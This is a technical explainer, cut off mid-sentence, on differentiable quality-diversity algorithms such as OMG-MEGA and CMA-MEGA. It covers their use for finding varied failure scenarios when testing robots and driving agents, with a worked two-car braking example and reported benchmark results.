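# Differentiable quality-diversity: using gradients of the failure score and the behavior measures to find varied failures

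## What is being searched for, and what does a gradient add?

Quality-diversity (QD) optimization searches for a collection of good solutions that differ in characteristics the user chooses beforehand, whereas ordinary optimization returns only the best solution it can find. Researchers have used QD to produce robot gaits and video game levels, and to test autonomous agents in simulation. In testing, the solutions are scenarios, and a scenario is good when the agent does badly in it. Differentiable quality-diversity (DQD) is the special case in which the search can also use derivatives, which describe how a small change to the scenario would change the score and the chosen characteristics.

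A test scenario is defined by a list of numbers, the *scenario parameters* θ, such as where objects stand, how fast other vehicles move, and how a simulated person behaves. A simulator runs the agent through the scenario and returns a failure objective and a set of measures. The *failure objective* f is higher when the agent comes closer to failing or fails more severely. The *measures* m, also called behavior descriptors, are the characteristics the tester wants to vary across scenarios. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, gives the example of a robot arm that puts a cooking pot back on the stove after a person has emptied it. In this example, f is the negative of task performance, and the two measures are how rationally the simulated person behaves and how far the pot is from the stove. If the person forgets to pour out the boiling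 water and the stove is far away, the arm reaches its torque limit and drops the pot.

The search places each scenario in an *archive*, which divides the range of the measures into cells. Each cell keeps only the highest-scoring scenario found there. The dropped pot scenario goes into a cell for low rationality and long distance, so its score is compared only with those of other scenarios of that kind.

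### Two braking cars

In a small example, two cars travel in one lane at the same speed v, with a gap g between them. The lead car brakes at a constant rate a until it stops. The tested car holds its speed for a reaction time of 1 s, then brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops too. The scenario parameters are θ = (g, v, a).

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers v²/(2b). The lead car therefore covers v²/(2a). The tested car covers v metres during its one second of reaction and v²/12 while braking. Since the lead car started g metres ahead,

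final gap = g + v²/(2a) − v − v²/12.

With g = 30 m, v = 20 m/s and a = 8 m/s², the final gap is 30 + 25 − 20 − 33.33 ≈ 1.67 m. The failure objective is minus the final gap, here −1.67, so it rises as the cars come to rest closer together and turns positive when they collide. The first measure is the headway, g/v = 1.5 s, which is the time the tested car needs to cover the gap at its initial speed. The second is the lead car's stopping distance, v²/(2a) = 25 m.

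The formula gives the gap after both cars have stopped, but whether they touch depends on the smallest gap at any moment. The final gap is the smallest only if the lead car stops no later than the tested car, that is, if v/a ≤ 1 + v/6. The tested car is then never the slower of the two, so the gap can only shrink. The condition holds here, since the lead car stops after 2.5 s and the tested car after 4.33 s. At 20 m/s it fails if the lead car brakes at less than about 4.6 m/s². With g = 5 m and a = 4 m/s², the formula again gives 1.67 m, but the tested car closes 6 m on the lead car in the first three seconds and hits it.

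A negative final gap means a collision, as it does in the derivation of a safe following distance in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). That derivation is more cautious than the example because it allows for the rear car accelerating during its response time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) covers the same single-lane situation, with comfortable braking by the rear car and emergency braking by the front car. The tested car's gentler braking, at 6 m/s², follows that pattern.

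With three parameters and two measures, many scenarios can have the same measure values. If the speed rises to 22 m/s, the gap to 33 m and the lead car's braking to 9.68 m/s², the headway is still 1.5 s and the stopping distance still 25 m, but the final gap becomes −4.33 m. The new scenario falls in the same cell and has a higher objective, so it replaces the near miss.

### Why a map is worth more than the worst case

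In the braking example, the worst scenario is obvious without a search. It combines no gap, top speed and the hardest braking the simulator allows, and nearly any car would fail it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, make the same point about robots that assist a person. The most adversarial scenario is a user who pushes the joystick steadily the wrong way, which is easy to find but unlikely to happen. A developer would rather know how noisy the user's input can become before the robot fails, or how far apart two objects must be for the robot to tell which one the user wants. The developer can read both from an archive whose axes are input noise and the distance between the objects.

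Their experiment tested a robot arm that infers from joystick input which of two bottles a person wants, and moves toward it. Each scenario was defined by nine numbers, which gave the positions of the bottles and five sideways disturbances in the simulated person's path. The search maximized the time to reach the right bottle, with a limit of 10 s. Some failures were predictable, such as choosing the wrong bottle after very noisy input. Others occurred with nearly perfect input. When one bottle stood close behind the other, the robot stopped at the front one and stayed there. The researchers traced both kinds of failure to a term in the robot's cost function that decreased near any object, which made the robot overconfident about whichever bottle was close. Both examples disappeared when they removed the term. They also reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm. Every timeout in this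 experiment scores the same 10 s, so a search that only maximized the time would have gained nothing by finding a second kind of failure after the first.

Two numbers summarize how good an archive is. *Coverage* is the share of cells that hold a scenario. The *QD-score* is the sum of the objective values over all cells, often divided by the number of cells so that archives of different resolution can be compared. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) notes that the QD-score captures both quality and coverage. A higher score therefore does not show which of them improved. The objective must never be negative, because an empty cell counts as zero. In the braking example, a filled cell worth −1.67 would lower the total, so a tester would first add a constant to f.

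### Searching without gradients

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in full MAP-Elites, the simplest widely used QD algorithm. MAP-Elites starts with a batch of random solutions and places each in its cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, copies the solution there with small random changes, and evaluates the copy. It keeps the copy if the copy's cell is empty or if the copy beats the solution already there. A mediocre solution in one cell can thus be the parent of an excellent one in another. Some cells may never be filled, because no solution has those measure values or the search failed to reach them, and low coverage alone is not enough to tell which.

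MAP-Elites perturbs every parameter with noise of a fixed size. CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, adjusts its noise during the search, but it searches for a single optimum and keeps no archive. In *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, Hansen (2016) describes how the algorithm draws a batch of candidates from a Gaussian distribution, ranks them by their objective values, and moves the center of the distribution to a weighted average of the better ones. It also stretches the distribution along directions that recently improved the objective and adjusts its overall width. The algorithm needs only the candidates' objective values, which is what "black box" means in this literature.

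*Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) introduced CMA-ME, which keeps the archive of MAP-Elites but draws candidates from several CMA-ES searches running side by side. In its most used form, the algorithm ranks candidates by how much they improve the archive. Candidates that open a new cell come first, ordered by objective value, followed by those that beat an existing occupant, ordered by margin. This ranking shifts each search's Gaussian toward regions where the archive is still easy to improve. When a whole batch leaves the archive unchanged, the search restarts from a randomly chosen occupant.

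These methods do well when there are few parameters. In the joystick experiment, after 10,000 simulated scenarios, MAP-Elites had filled 62.8% of an archive whose axes were the distance between the bottles and the user's rationality. Uniform random sampling filled 22.3%, and CMA-ES, which gathers around high-scoring scenarios, filled 24.8%. Scenarios spread evenly over the parameters do not spread evenly over the measures, and this distortion is why random sampling filled so little of the archive. Nikolaidis gives the example of measuring the average distance between objects in a scene. If a program scatters the objects at random, that average is almost always near its expected value, and scenes with everything packed together or pushed to the edges almost never occur.

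The distortion grows with the number of parameters. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) isolates this effect in a benchmark where each solution has 1,000 parameters. One measure is the sum of the first 500 parameters' contributions, and the other is the sum of the last 500. Each parameter can contribute between −5.12 and 5.12, so each measure ranges from −2,560 to 2,560. Reaching an end of that range requires all 500 parameters to be at the same limit, while in a random sample the high and low values mostly cancel. The standard deviation of one uniformly drawn parameter is about 2.96, and that of a sum of 500 is about 66. Nearly all samples fall within three standard deviations of zero on each measure, which spans about 8 of the archive's 100 columns and 8 of its 100 rows. Random sampling therefore reaches only about 60 of the 10,000 cells.

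MAP-Elites does only slightly better than that. After 10,000 iterations of 36 candidates each, it had filled 1.17% of the archive. Its noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 per parameter, which shifts a sum of 500 parameters by about 11 units. A cell is 51 units wide, so most copies land in their parent's cell or next to it. Larger noise would not help, because the benchmark penalizes any parameter that exceeds its limit. At 10.24, twice the limit, a parameter contributes only 0.5. CMA-ME, which can also reshape its Gaussian, reached 1.21%. Reshaping had helped in the earlier study, where one version of CMA-ME filled 61% of the cells with 20 parameters and 28% with 100, compared with 40% and 16% for MAP-Elites. With 1,000 parameters, CMA-ME has to learn about 500,000 separate entries of the covariance matrix from the rankings alone.

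The sum is an artificial measure that its designers chose because it is hard. But Fontaine and colleagues reported similar trouble in a card game. Their search struggled to vary the average match length, even though match length probably did not depend linearly on the parameters.

### Gradients and the differentiable problem

The *gradient* of a function is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each parameter. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when only that parameter changes, and the gradient points in the direction in which the output rises fastest. The obvious way to estimate a gradient is by finite differences: change one parameter by a small step, run the simulator again, and divide the change in the output by the size of the step. Repeating this for 1,000 parameters takes 1,000 extra runs for every scenario. A large step gives the average slope across the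 step rather than the slope at the starting point, while a tiny step changes the output so little that rounding error distorts the estimate.

*Automatic differentiation* avoids both problems. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that any numerical program is a sequence of elementary operations, such as additions, products and sines, whose derivatives are known. The chain rule combines these derivatives into the derivative of the whole program. Their example is y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. With respect to x₁, the logarithm has derivative 1/2, the product has derivative 5 and the sine has derivative 0, so the total is 5.5. If x₁ rises by 0.01, y rises by about 0.055.

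The amount of computation a gradient takes depends on the order in which its derivatives are calculated. In forward mode, the program calculates derivatives as it runs, and each pass covers one input. In reverse mode, it runs once, stores its intermediate values, and then works back from the output, so a single backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every input. Baydin and colleagues found that, for a physics formula with 50 variables, the gradient took 28.6 times as much computation as the formula itself by finite differences and about twice as much in reverse mode. Reverse mode needs more memory, though, and the amount can grow with the number of operations in the program. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) points out that a QD search needs one gradient for the objective and one for each measure.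 A search with two measures therefore needs three backward passes, whether the scenario has three parameters or a thousand.

The formal problem can now be stated as Fontaine and Nikolaidis gave it in 2021. Let the objective be a function f: ℝⁿ → ℝ and let the k measures together form a function m: ℝⁿ → ℝᵏ. The set of values that m can take is the measure space S. The QD problem is to find, for every point s in S, a θ with m(θ) = s for which f(θ) is as large as possible. Because S is continuous, this would take infinitely many solutions. Algorithms in the MAP-Elites family therefore divide S into M cells and look for one solution θᵢ per cell, so as to

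maximize f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_M).

This sum is the QD-score before any division by M. The DQD problem adds only the condition that f and each of the measures m₁, …, m_k are first-order differentiable. The braking example, with n = 3 and k = 2, meets this condition wherever v and a are positive. The definition assumes that the search receives exact gradients. This excludes methods that estimate gradients from samples, as reinforcement learning does, and most simulators used for scenario testing, which do not supply gradients.

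A gradient gives the search a direction, so a step of the same length can change a measure much more. In the benchmark with 1,000 parameters, a typical MAP-Elites perturbation has a length of about 15.8 (0.5 times the square root of 1,000) and shifts one of the sums by about 11 units. A step of that length along the gradient of the sum raises each of its 500 parameters by about 0.71 and shifts the sum by about 354 units, nearly seven cells, as long as no parameter passes its limit. The second shift is about 32 times the first, and 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. For small steps on any smooth measure with n parameters, the ratio is typically about √n, because a random direction in n dimensions typically has only 1/√n of its length along any one chosen direction. For the two braking cars, with three parameters, the ratio is only about 1.7, and random perturbation would fill that archive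 easily.

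## How does a step along both kinds of gradient work?

OMG-MEGA is the simplest algorithm for the DQD problem. Fontaine and Nikolaidis built it from MAP-Elites by changing only the way the algorithm perturbs a scenario. The name stands for Objective and Measure Gradient MAP-Elites via a Gradient Arborescence, an arborescence being a tree whose branches all lead away from one root. MAP-Elites adds random noise to every parameter. OMG-MEGA draws just k + 1 random numbers, the *gradient coefficients* c₀, c₁, …, c_k, and moves the scenario to

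θ′ = θ + |c₀|∇f(θ) + c₁∇m₁(θ) + … + c_k∇m_k(θ).

It then simulates θ′ and places it in the archive by the usual rule. It draws the coefficients from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation σ_g that stays fixed throughout the run. σ_g sets the typical step length.

The absolute value keeps the objective's weight positive because each cell keeps only its highest-scoring scenario. Without it, half of all steps would move toward milder failures. Neither high nor low values of a measure are better, and the archive needs scenarios with both short and long headways, so each measure's coefficient can be positive or negative. The coefficient's sign and size determine where in the archive the step leads.

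From one scenario, OMG-MEGA can only make candidates along combinations of k + 1 directions, whereas random noise spreads over all n. In the benchmark with 1,000 parameters and two measures, it searches three directions instead of 1,000. This restriction loses little near the scenario, because a small step at right angles to all the gradients changes neither the score nor the measures. The gradients also change from place to place in most problems, so later steps can go in directions that earlier ones could not. The reduction depends on having few measures. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* includes a task with 240 parameters and 784 measures, where k + 1 is larger than n.

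### Branches from one near miss

The near miss in the braking example had g = 30 m, v = 20 m/s and a = 8 m/s². Differentiating the three formulas there with respect to (g, v, a) gives

∇f = (−1, 1.83, 3.13)
∇headway = (0.05, −0.075, 0)
∇stopping distance = (0, 2.5, −3.13).

The first line means that the failure score rises when the cars start closer together, drive faster, or when the lead car brakes harder. These gradients have lengths of about 3.76, 0.09 and 4.00. Dividing each by its own length gives

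(−0.27, 0.49, 0.83), (0.55, −0.83, 0) and (0, 0.62, −0.78).

With coefficients (1, 1, 0), the step is the sum of the first two vectors, (0.29, −0.34, 0.83). The new scenario has a gap of 30.29 m, a speed of 19.66 m/s and braking at 8.83 m/s². With (1, −1, 0), the step is the first vector minus the second. The table shows these two branches and two more that use the stopping distance.

| Coefficients (f, headway, stopping distance) | Headway | Stopping distance | Final gap |
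|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scenario | 1.50 s | 25.0 m | 1.67 m |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.54 s | 21.9 m | 0.31 m |
| (1, −1, 0) | 1.37 s | 25.7 m | −4.28 m |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.41 s | 27.7 m | −0.84 m |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1.50 s | 20.5 m | −2.48 m |

All four branches are worse for the tested car than the starting scenario, and three end in collisions. OMG-MEGA draws one set of coefficients each time it picks a scenario, so it would take several picks to produce branches like these.

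A measure can change even when its coefficient is zero. In the first branch, the lead car's stopping distance had a coefficient of zero but still fell by about 3 m. The step along ∇f increased the failure score by making the lead car brake harder, which also shortened its stopping distance.

A positive weight on the objective does not guarantee a higher score either. A longer headway makes the scenario safer, so the gradients of the objective and the headway partly oppose each other. With coefficients (1, 2, 0), the headway term outweighs the objective term, and the final gap widens to 2.55 m at a headway of 1.64 s. That scenario is milder than its parent, but it may still be the best one found so far at that headway.

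The gradients are exact only at the starting point. For the first branch, they predict a final gap of −0.01 m, a light touch, but the formula gives a near miss of 0.31 m. OMG-MEGA therefore has to simulate every branch, and it stores each one by its measured values.

The example also treats changes of 1 m, 1 m/s and 1 m/s² as equally large, which is arbitrary. If the tester had entered the speed in km/h, the derivative of f with respect to speed would be 0.51 instead of 1.83. A step along the raw gradient would change the speed by 0.51 km/h, or 0.14 m/s, which is a thirteenth of the change when speed is entered in m/s. Scaling the whole gradient to unit length does not fix this, because the units also affect the gradient's direction. A tester should first rescale the parameters, for instance so that each one's permitted range runs from 0 to 1.

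### Why the gradients need equal lengths

OMG-MEGA divides each gradient by its length before every step, which is called *normalization*. In the braking example, the headway gradient is about 40 times shorter than the other two. Without normalization, coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) would give headways of 1.34 s and 1.32 s. Reversing the sign of the headway coefficient would hardly change the scenario, so the search would have little control over the headway axis of its archive.

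Fontaine and Nikolaidis measured the effect of normalization by running OMG-MEGA with and without it on three benchmarks. Two use the 1,000 parameters and the two sums described earlier but have different objectives. In the *sphere* version, a solution scores higher the closer its parameters are to 2.048. The *Rastrigin* version adds ripples that create many local optima. The third is a flat robot arm with 1,000 joints. Its measures are the horizontal and vertical position of the arm's tip, and the score is highest when all joint angles are equal. Scores run from 0 to 100, and QD-scores are divided by the number of cells.

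| Benchmark | QD-score, normalized | QD-score, raw | Coverage, normalized | Coverage, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 71.58 | 56.96 | 92.09% | 67.30% |
| Rastrigin | 55.90 | 16.56 | 77.00% | 25.97% |
| Arm | 44.12 | 0.85 | 44.13% | 7.02% |

Step length alone does not explain why the raw version lost, because the researchers adjusted σ_g to correct for it. On the first two benchmarks, the average gradient had a length of about 20, so they lowered σ_g from 10 to 0.5. On the arm, they tried seven values from 100 down to 0.0001 and kept the smallest, which worked best.

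No single value of σ_g could have fixed the search on the arm with raw gradients, because the objective gradient had a length of about 0.01 and the measure gradients about 100. At σ_g = 0.0001, a typical step moves the joints by about 0.01 along a measure gradient and by about 0.000001 along the objective gradient, so quality had practically no effect on the search. The average score of a filled cell, which is the QD-score divided by the coverage, was about 12 on the arm with raw gradients and almost 100 with normalized ones.

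The sphere results have a different cause. The gradient of a squared distance grows in proportion to the distance, so far from the optimum the objective's gradient outweighs those of the measures. Without normalization, the search easily filled the cells near the best solution but struggled to fill those where only lower scores are possible. Its filled cells averaged about 85, against 78 with normalization, but there were far fewer of them, so a tester comparing only average failure scores would have chosen the worse archive.

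Normalization also discards the gradient's length, which usually shrinks near a smooth optimum and so shortens the steps of ordinary gradient ascent. After normalization, a nearly flat function moves the scenario as far as a steep one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis accept this because QD needs the scenarios on the way to an extreme as much as the extreme itself, so the algorithm should control the step length. A gradient of exactly zero can't be normalized, because its length is zero and the division is undefined. The example code of QDax, an open-source QD library, replaces the undefined result with zero, which leaves that function out of the step.

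### Following only the objective

A simpler approach uses gradients only to improve the score and relies on random noise for variety. *Policy Gradient Assisted MAP-Elites* (Nilsson and Cully, 2021) applies this approach to neural networks that control simulated walking robots. Its algorithm, PGA-MAP-Elites, trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow an action. The critic learns from recordings of all the controllers evaluated so far and is used to estimate the gradient of the score. The algorithm creates some new controllers by following this gradient and others by randomly varying controllers in the archive.

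Fontaine and Nikolaidis wrote a version with exact gradients in place of these estimates, OG-MAP-Elites, to test whether the measure gradients matter. It first adds noise to a scenario from the archive, as MAP-Elites does, and evaluates the result θ′. It then takes one step up the objective's gradient,

θ″ = θ′ + η∇f(θ′),

where η is a fixed step size, and evaluates θ″ too. Both scenarios can enter the archive. Nothing in the second step aims at new measure values.

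On the sphere benchmark, this algorithm found an essentially perfect solution but filled only 1.67% of the archive, little more than plain MAP-Elites. On the arm benchmark, it had a higher QD-score than OMG-MEGA. Good arm solutions, which have nearly equal joint angles, occupy a small region of the parameter space. The objective's gradient leads into that region, and noise then spreads the solutions across neighboring cells. OMG-MEGA reached the extreme tip positions but left cells near them empty. So measure gradients help most when noise cannot change the measures much, and they can matter less than the objective's gradient when good solutions are harder to find than varied ones.

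Results also depend on whether noise and gradient steps are applied to the same scenario. PGA-MAP-Elites applies them to separate scenarios, whereas OG-MAP-Elites always adds noise before the gradient step. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis separated the two operations, the QD-score on the arm rose from 57.21 to 65.72, probably because a scenario could now take several gradient steps in a row. On the sphere, the score fell from 1.36 to 1.15 because separating the operations left less of the budget for noise, which was the only means of exploration there.

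Evidence from the walking robots supports a similar division of labor. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) tested PGA-MAP-Elites on four walking tasks, using controllers with about 20,000 network weights each. It achieved the highest QD-score on every task, but the gradient operation was essential only early in the search, when it located regions with good controllers. QD-PG, which improves half of its controllers along an estimated gradient of the score and half along an estimated gradient of diversity, did worse than PGA-MAP-Elites, which uses only the score gradient. Flageat and colleagues note that QD-PG uses the novelty of the robot's state at each moment to estimate the novelty of the whole walk, and that this may not work in these tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence against using exact gradients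 of the behavior measures.

*MAP-elites with descriptor-conditioned gradients and archive distillation into a single policy* (2023) found that PGA-MAP-Elites, whose gradient steps follow only the objective, did poorly on other tasks, where higher reward did not lead toward scenarios that improve the archive. The paper's method uses a critic that also takes measure values into account, which raised the QD-score by 82% on average over PGA-MAP-Elites on a set of difficult walking tasks.

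### Scenarios with discrete choices

A scenario often includes choices that are not quantities, such as whether the vehicle ahead is a car or a bicycle. Adding a gradient to such a choice gives a value between the options, which no simulator can run. Rounding to the nearest option makes the scenario runnable again, but it can undo the step or produce a scenario that does not lie in the gradient's direction.

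Boige, Richard and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Quality Diversity for the Illumination of Discrete Spaces*, use the gradient to choose which option to switch. Their method, ME-GIDE (MAP-Elites with a Gradient-Informed Discrete Emitter), represents each choice as a list with one entry per option, with 1 for the current option and 0 for the others. Like OMG-MEGA, it draws random coefficients and forms a weighted sum of the objective and the measures. It then estimates how much a switch would raise that sum by subtracting the old option's derivative from the new option's. One gradient of the sum gives an estimate for every possible single switch.

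ME-GIDE picks a switch at random, with probability proportional to e^(gain/T), where gain is the switch's estimated gain and T is a temperature. A lower temperature favors high estimates more strongly. For three switches with estimated gains of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives about 87%, 12% and 2%. A suitable temperature differs between problems and changes during a search, so the algorithm adjusts T to keep the randomness of the choice near a level that the user sets. At the highest level, every switch is equally likely, and ME-GIDE becomes MAP-Elites with random switches.

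Boige and colleagues tested ME-GIDE on protein sequences, black-and-white images of digits, and two tasks with codes for an image generator. Each code has 1,024 positions with 512 options per position, so there are more than 500,000 possible single switches. ME-GIDE had a higher QD-score than MAP-Elites in every experiment. It also beat a version of OMG-MEGA that rounds its steps, except on the digits, where each pixel has only two options. On the proteins and the image codes, the rounded OMG-MEGA did worse than random switches at every step size tried. All methods evaluated the same number of candidates, so the comparison doesn't count the extra computation needed for gradients.

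For 1,000 random codes, Boige and colleagues calculated the true gain of every single switch and found an average correlation of only 0.59 with the estimated gains. That was enough to guide the search. The method also requires the objective and measures to have derivatives with respect to the options, even though the search never runs a mixture of two options. The neural networks in these experiments accept such mixtures, but a driving simulator may not, for example if it can only load either a car or a bicycle. The experiments also had only discrete parameters, so a scenario with both vehicle types and speeds would need to combine ME-GIDE's switches with OMG-MEGA's steps.

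### Fixed steps overshoot the edge

For continuous parameters, the main weakness of OMG-MEGA is that σ_g never changes. With the value of 10 used on the sphere benchmark, a typical step along the first measure's normalized gradient raises each of 500 parameters by about 0.45. Their sum rises by about 224, or more than four cells, which is useful in the middle of the archive.

The same step fails near the edge of the archive. If all 500 parameters equal 5.0, their sum is 2,500 and the scenario lies in the second-to-last column. The step raises each parameter to about 5.45, past its limit of 5.12, so the benchmark's penalty makes each one contribute only 0.94 to the sum. The sum drops to about 470, and the new scenario lands about 40 columns back toward the middle.

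A step moves outward without crossing the limit only if the coefficient is between 0 and about 2.7. Ignoring the objective's part of the step, a random draw with a standard deviation of 10 falls in that range about 11% of the time. Near a corner of the archive, the coefficients for both measures must fall in that range at once, which happens in about 1% of steps.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis explain that each parameter's derivative stays at 1 all the way to its limit, so the step does not shrink as the scenario approaches the edge. Even if the derivatives did shrink, normalization would restore the step to its full length. Setting σ_g to 1 would make overshooting rarer, but a typical step would then shift the sum by only 22 units, less than half a cell, and crossing the archive would take many more steps. To take long steps in the middle and short ones at the edge, a search has to adapt its coefficients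 as it goes, as CMA-MEGA does.

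## How does CMA-MEGA choose its steps, and what did it gain?

CMA-MEGA, short for Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Elites via a Gradient Arborescence, takes the same kind of step as OMG-MEGA but adjusts the distribution of the gradient coefficients as it goes. Fontaine and Nikolaidis built it from CMA-ME, but it runs CMA-ES on these coefficients instead of the scenario parameters. In a problem with 1,000 parameters and two measures, CMA-ES therefore adapts a Gaussian over three coefficients instead of 1,000 parameters, and its covariance matrix has 6 distinct entries instead of about 500,000.

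### One iteration

OMG-MEGA picks its parents from the archive afresh each time. CMA-MEGA keeps one current scenario θ and moves it a little in every iteration. It starts with a Gaussian over (c₀, c₁, …, c_k) that has mean zero and a spread set by σ_g. Each iteration then goes through these steps:

1. Simulate θ and compute the gradients of the objective and of every measure there.
2. Normalize each gradient, as in OMG-MEGA.
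3. Offer θ to the archive under the usual rule.
4. Draw λ coefficient vectors from the Gaussian. For each one, add c₀∇f + c₁∇m₁ + … + c_k∇m_k to θ, simulate the resulting branch, and offer it to the archive.
5. Rank the branches by how much they improved the archive, with new cells first, as in CMA-ME.
6. Move θ by η times a weighted sum of the steps that led to the branches, where η is a fixed learning rate and higher-ranked steps have larger weights.
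7. Let CMA-ES update the Gaussian with the same ranking.
8. If the archive did not change, reset the Gaussian to its starting state and move θ to a randomly chosen occupant of the archive.

Each iteration runs λ + 1 simulations but needs gradients only at θ. In the 2021 experiments, λ was 36, so each iteration used 37 simulations and one set of gradients.

The weighted sum in step 6 is equivalent to averaging the branches' coefficients with the same weights and taking one step, because all branches use the same gradients. CMA-ES also moves the mean of its Gaussian to that average. With η = 1, θ therefore moves to the point given by the new mean coefficients, and the next batch of branches starts there, biased in the same direction. The search continues in a direction for as long as doing so fills new cells.

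### Four branches from the near miss

To see how the ranking works in the braking example, suppose the archive has headway columns 0.2 s wide and stopping-distance rows 5 m high. It holds the near miss, with a headway of 1.5 s, a stopping distance of 25 m and a final gap of 1.67 m. It also holds a collision with a final gap of −1 m, in the neighboring column for headways from 1.2 to 1.4 s. Each score is the failure objective plus 10, which keeps all the scores positive, so the near miss scores 8.33 and the collision scores 11.

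Suppose θ is at the near miss and CMA-MEGA draws the four coefficient vectors below. A real run would draw more vectors, and their coefficients would not be whole numbers.

| Rank | Coefficients (f, headway, stopping distance) | Final gap | Score | Effect on the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.31 m | 9.69 | Opens a cell |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 0) | 7.40 m | 2.60 | Opens a cell |
| 3 | (1, −1, 0) | −4.28 m | 14.28 | Beats the old collision by 3.28 |
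| 4 | (1, 0, 1) | −0.84 m | 10.84 | Beats the near miss by 2.51 |

All four branches enter the archive, and the ranking affects only where the search goes next. The two collisions rank last. The branch in which the cars stop 7.4 m apart ranks above both because it is the first scenario in its cell, at a headway of 1.65 s.

The usual CMA-ES weights ignore the worse half of a batch. With four branches, they give about 0.8 to the best and 0.2 to the second best, so the weighted average of the coefficients is (0.6, 1, 0). With η = 1, θ moves to a headway of 1.56 s and a final gap of 1.65 m, barely below the initial 1.67 m. The current scenario is thus a base for making branches and need not be a severe failure itself. Here it moves toward longer headways, where the archive still has empty cells.

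The order of simulation matters slightly because, in the published pseudocode, each branch enters the archive before the next one is compared with it. If two branches land in the same empty cell, only the earlier one counts as filling a new cell.

### Shorter steps at the edge

Adapting the coefficients addresses the overshooting that limits OMG-MEGA. Near the edge of the sphere benchmark's archive, only about 11% of random draws, or about four in a batch of 36, move outward without overshooting. Most of the others land in the middle of the archive, where the cells are likely to already contain good solutions once the search has run for a while.

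The few short outward steps then rank highest. CMA-ES moves the mean coefficient to a small positive value and narrows the Gaussian along that axis, so the next batch contains more short steps. A restart widens the Gaussian again, so the search can take long steps from its current position.

σ_g sets only the starting spread, so its exact value should matter less here. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found CMA-MEGA fairly robust to its settings on the linear projection and arm benchmarks. In their pseudocode, they call σ_g a step size but use it as a variance, so QDax's *Optimizing with CMA-MEGA in Jax* starts from 3.16, the square root of the published 10.

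### A negative weight on the failure objective

OMG-MEGA uses the absolute value of c₀, but the pseudocode for CMA-MEGA keeps the sign. About half of the first draws therefore produce steps toward milder failures, as the branch (−1, 1, 0) did.

In a blog post explaining the algorithm, szhaovas (2022) suggests that forcing the objective's weight to be positive would be redundant, because the archive already favors high scores. Taking the absolute value would also distort the averaging, because coefficients of 1 and −1 on the objective would produce the same branch but average to 0, which matches neither branch's step.

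Some cells are also easier to reach by decreasing the objective. On the sphere benchmark, the best solution has every parameter at 2.048, and the lowest-scoring corner of the archive requires every parameter to be −5.12. The objective's gradient points back toward the optimum all the way to that corner, so a search that can give the objective a negative weight can use the gradient to move toward the corner. In the braking example, long headways correspond to that corner, since even the worst scenario there may be mild.

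### What the ranking maximizes

The ranking in step 5 combines two rules, one for new cells and one for occupied cells. Fontaine and Nikolaidis showed that sorting by a single quantity gives the same order. That quantity is the undivided QD-score plus a bonus for every filled cell,

J₂ = Σ [f(θᵢ) + bᵢC],

where bᵢ is 1 if cell i is filled and 0 if it is empty. The bonus C is a constant larger than twice the difference between the highest and lowest possible objective values. If scores run from 0 to 100, C could be 201. Ranking the branches by how much each would raise J₂ reproduces the order in step 5, as three cases show:

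- If both branches open a cell, each adds its own score plus 201. The bonus is the same for both, so the higher score wins.
- If both branches beat an occupant, neither earns a bonus, so the larger margin wins.
- If one branch opens a cell and the other beats an occupant, the new cell adds at least 201 and the improvement at most 100, so the new cell always wins.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it behaves exactly as if J₂ were its objective. Akimoto and colleagues had already shown that the CMA-ES update approximates a step along the *natural gradient*, up to a scale factor, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis combined the two results.

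Shifting a Gaussian's mean by 1 barely changes the distribution if the standard deviation is 10, but moves it by two standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.5. With an ordinary gradient, both shifts count as the same size. The natural gradient measures a change by how much it alters the distribution, and points in the direction that improves the outcome fastest for a given amount of alteration. In CMA-MEGA, the distribution is the Gaussian over coefficients, so each update approximates the change to that Gaussian that would raise J₂ fastest.

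*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which builds a reinforcement-learning method on this family of algorithms, describes the move of θ as a natural gradient step in parameter space. But the 2021 derivation covers only the coefficients, and θ can move only along combinations of the k + 1 gradients weighted by those coefficients.

The derivation also holds θ and the archive fixed, although both change after every batch. Once a branch opens a new cell, that cell no longer offers a bonus, so the previously best direction may now be worth little. Fontaine and Nikolaidis assume that CMA-ES can cope with these changes. Their argument explains a single update but does not guarantee a good final archive.

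Because of the bonus, J₂ can rank branches differently from the QD-score that researchers use to judge the result. Suppose one branch raises a cell's score from 5 to 95 and another opens a cell with a score of 3. The first adds 90 to the sum of scores and the second adds 3, but with C = 201 the second adds 204 to J₂ and ranks higher. In failure search, CMA-MEGA therefore prioritizes finding a new kind of near miss over turning a known one into a collision. This suits a tester who wants a broad map early, but is less suitable when the budget is small and only severe failures matter.

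### The Adam variant

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also tested a version that changes only step 6. It moves θ with Adam, an optimizer widely used to train neural networks. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of past steps and a running average of their squares. It then moves the parameter by

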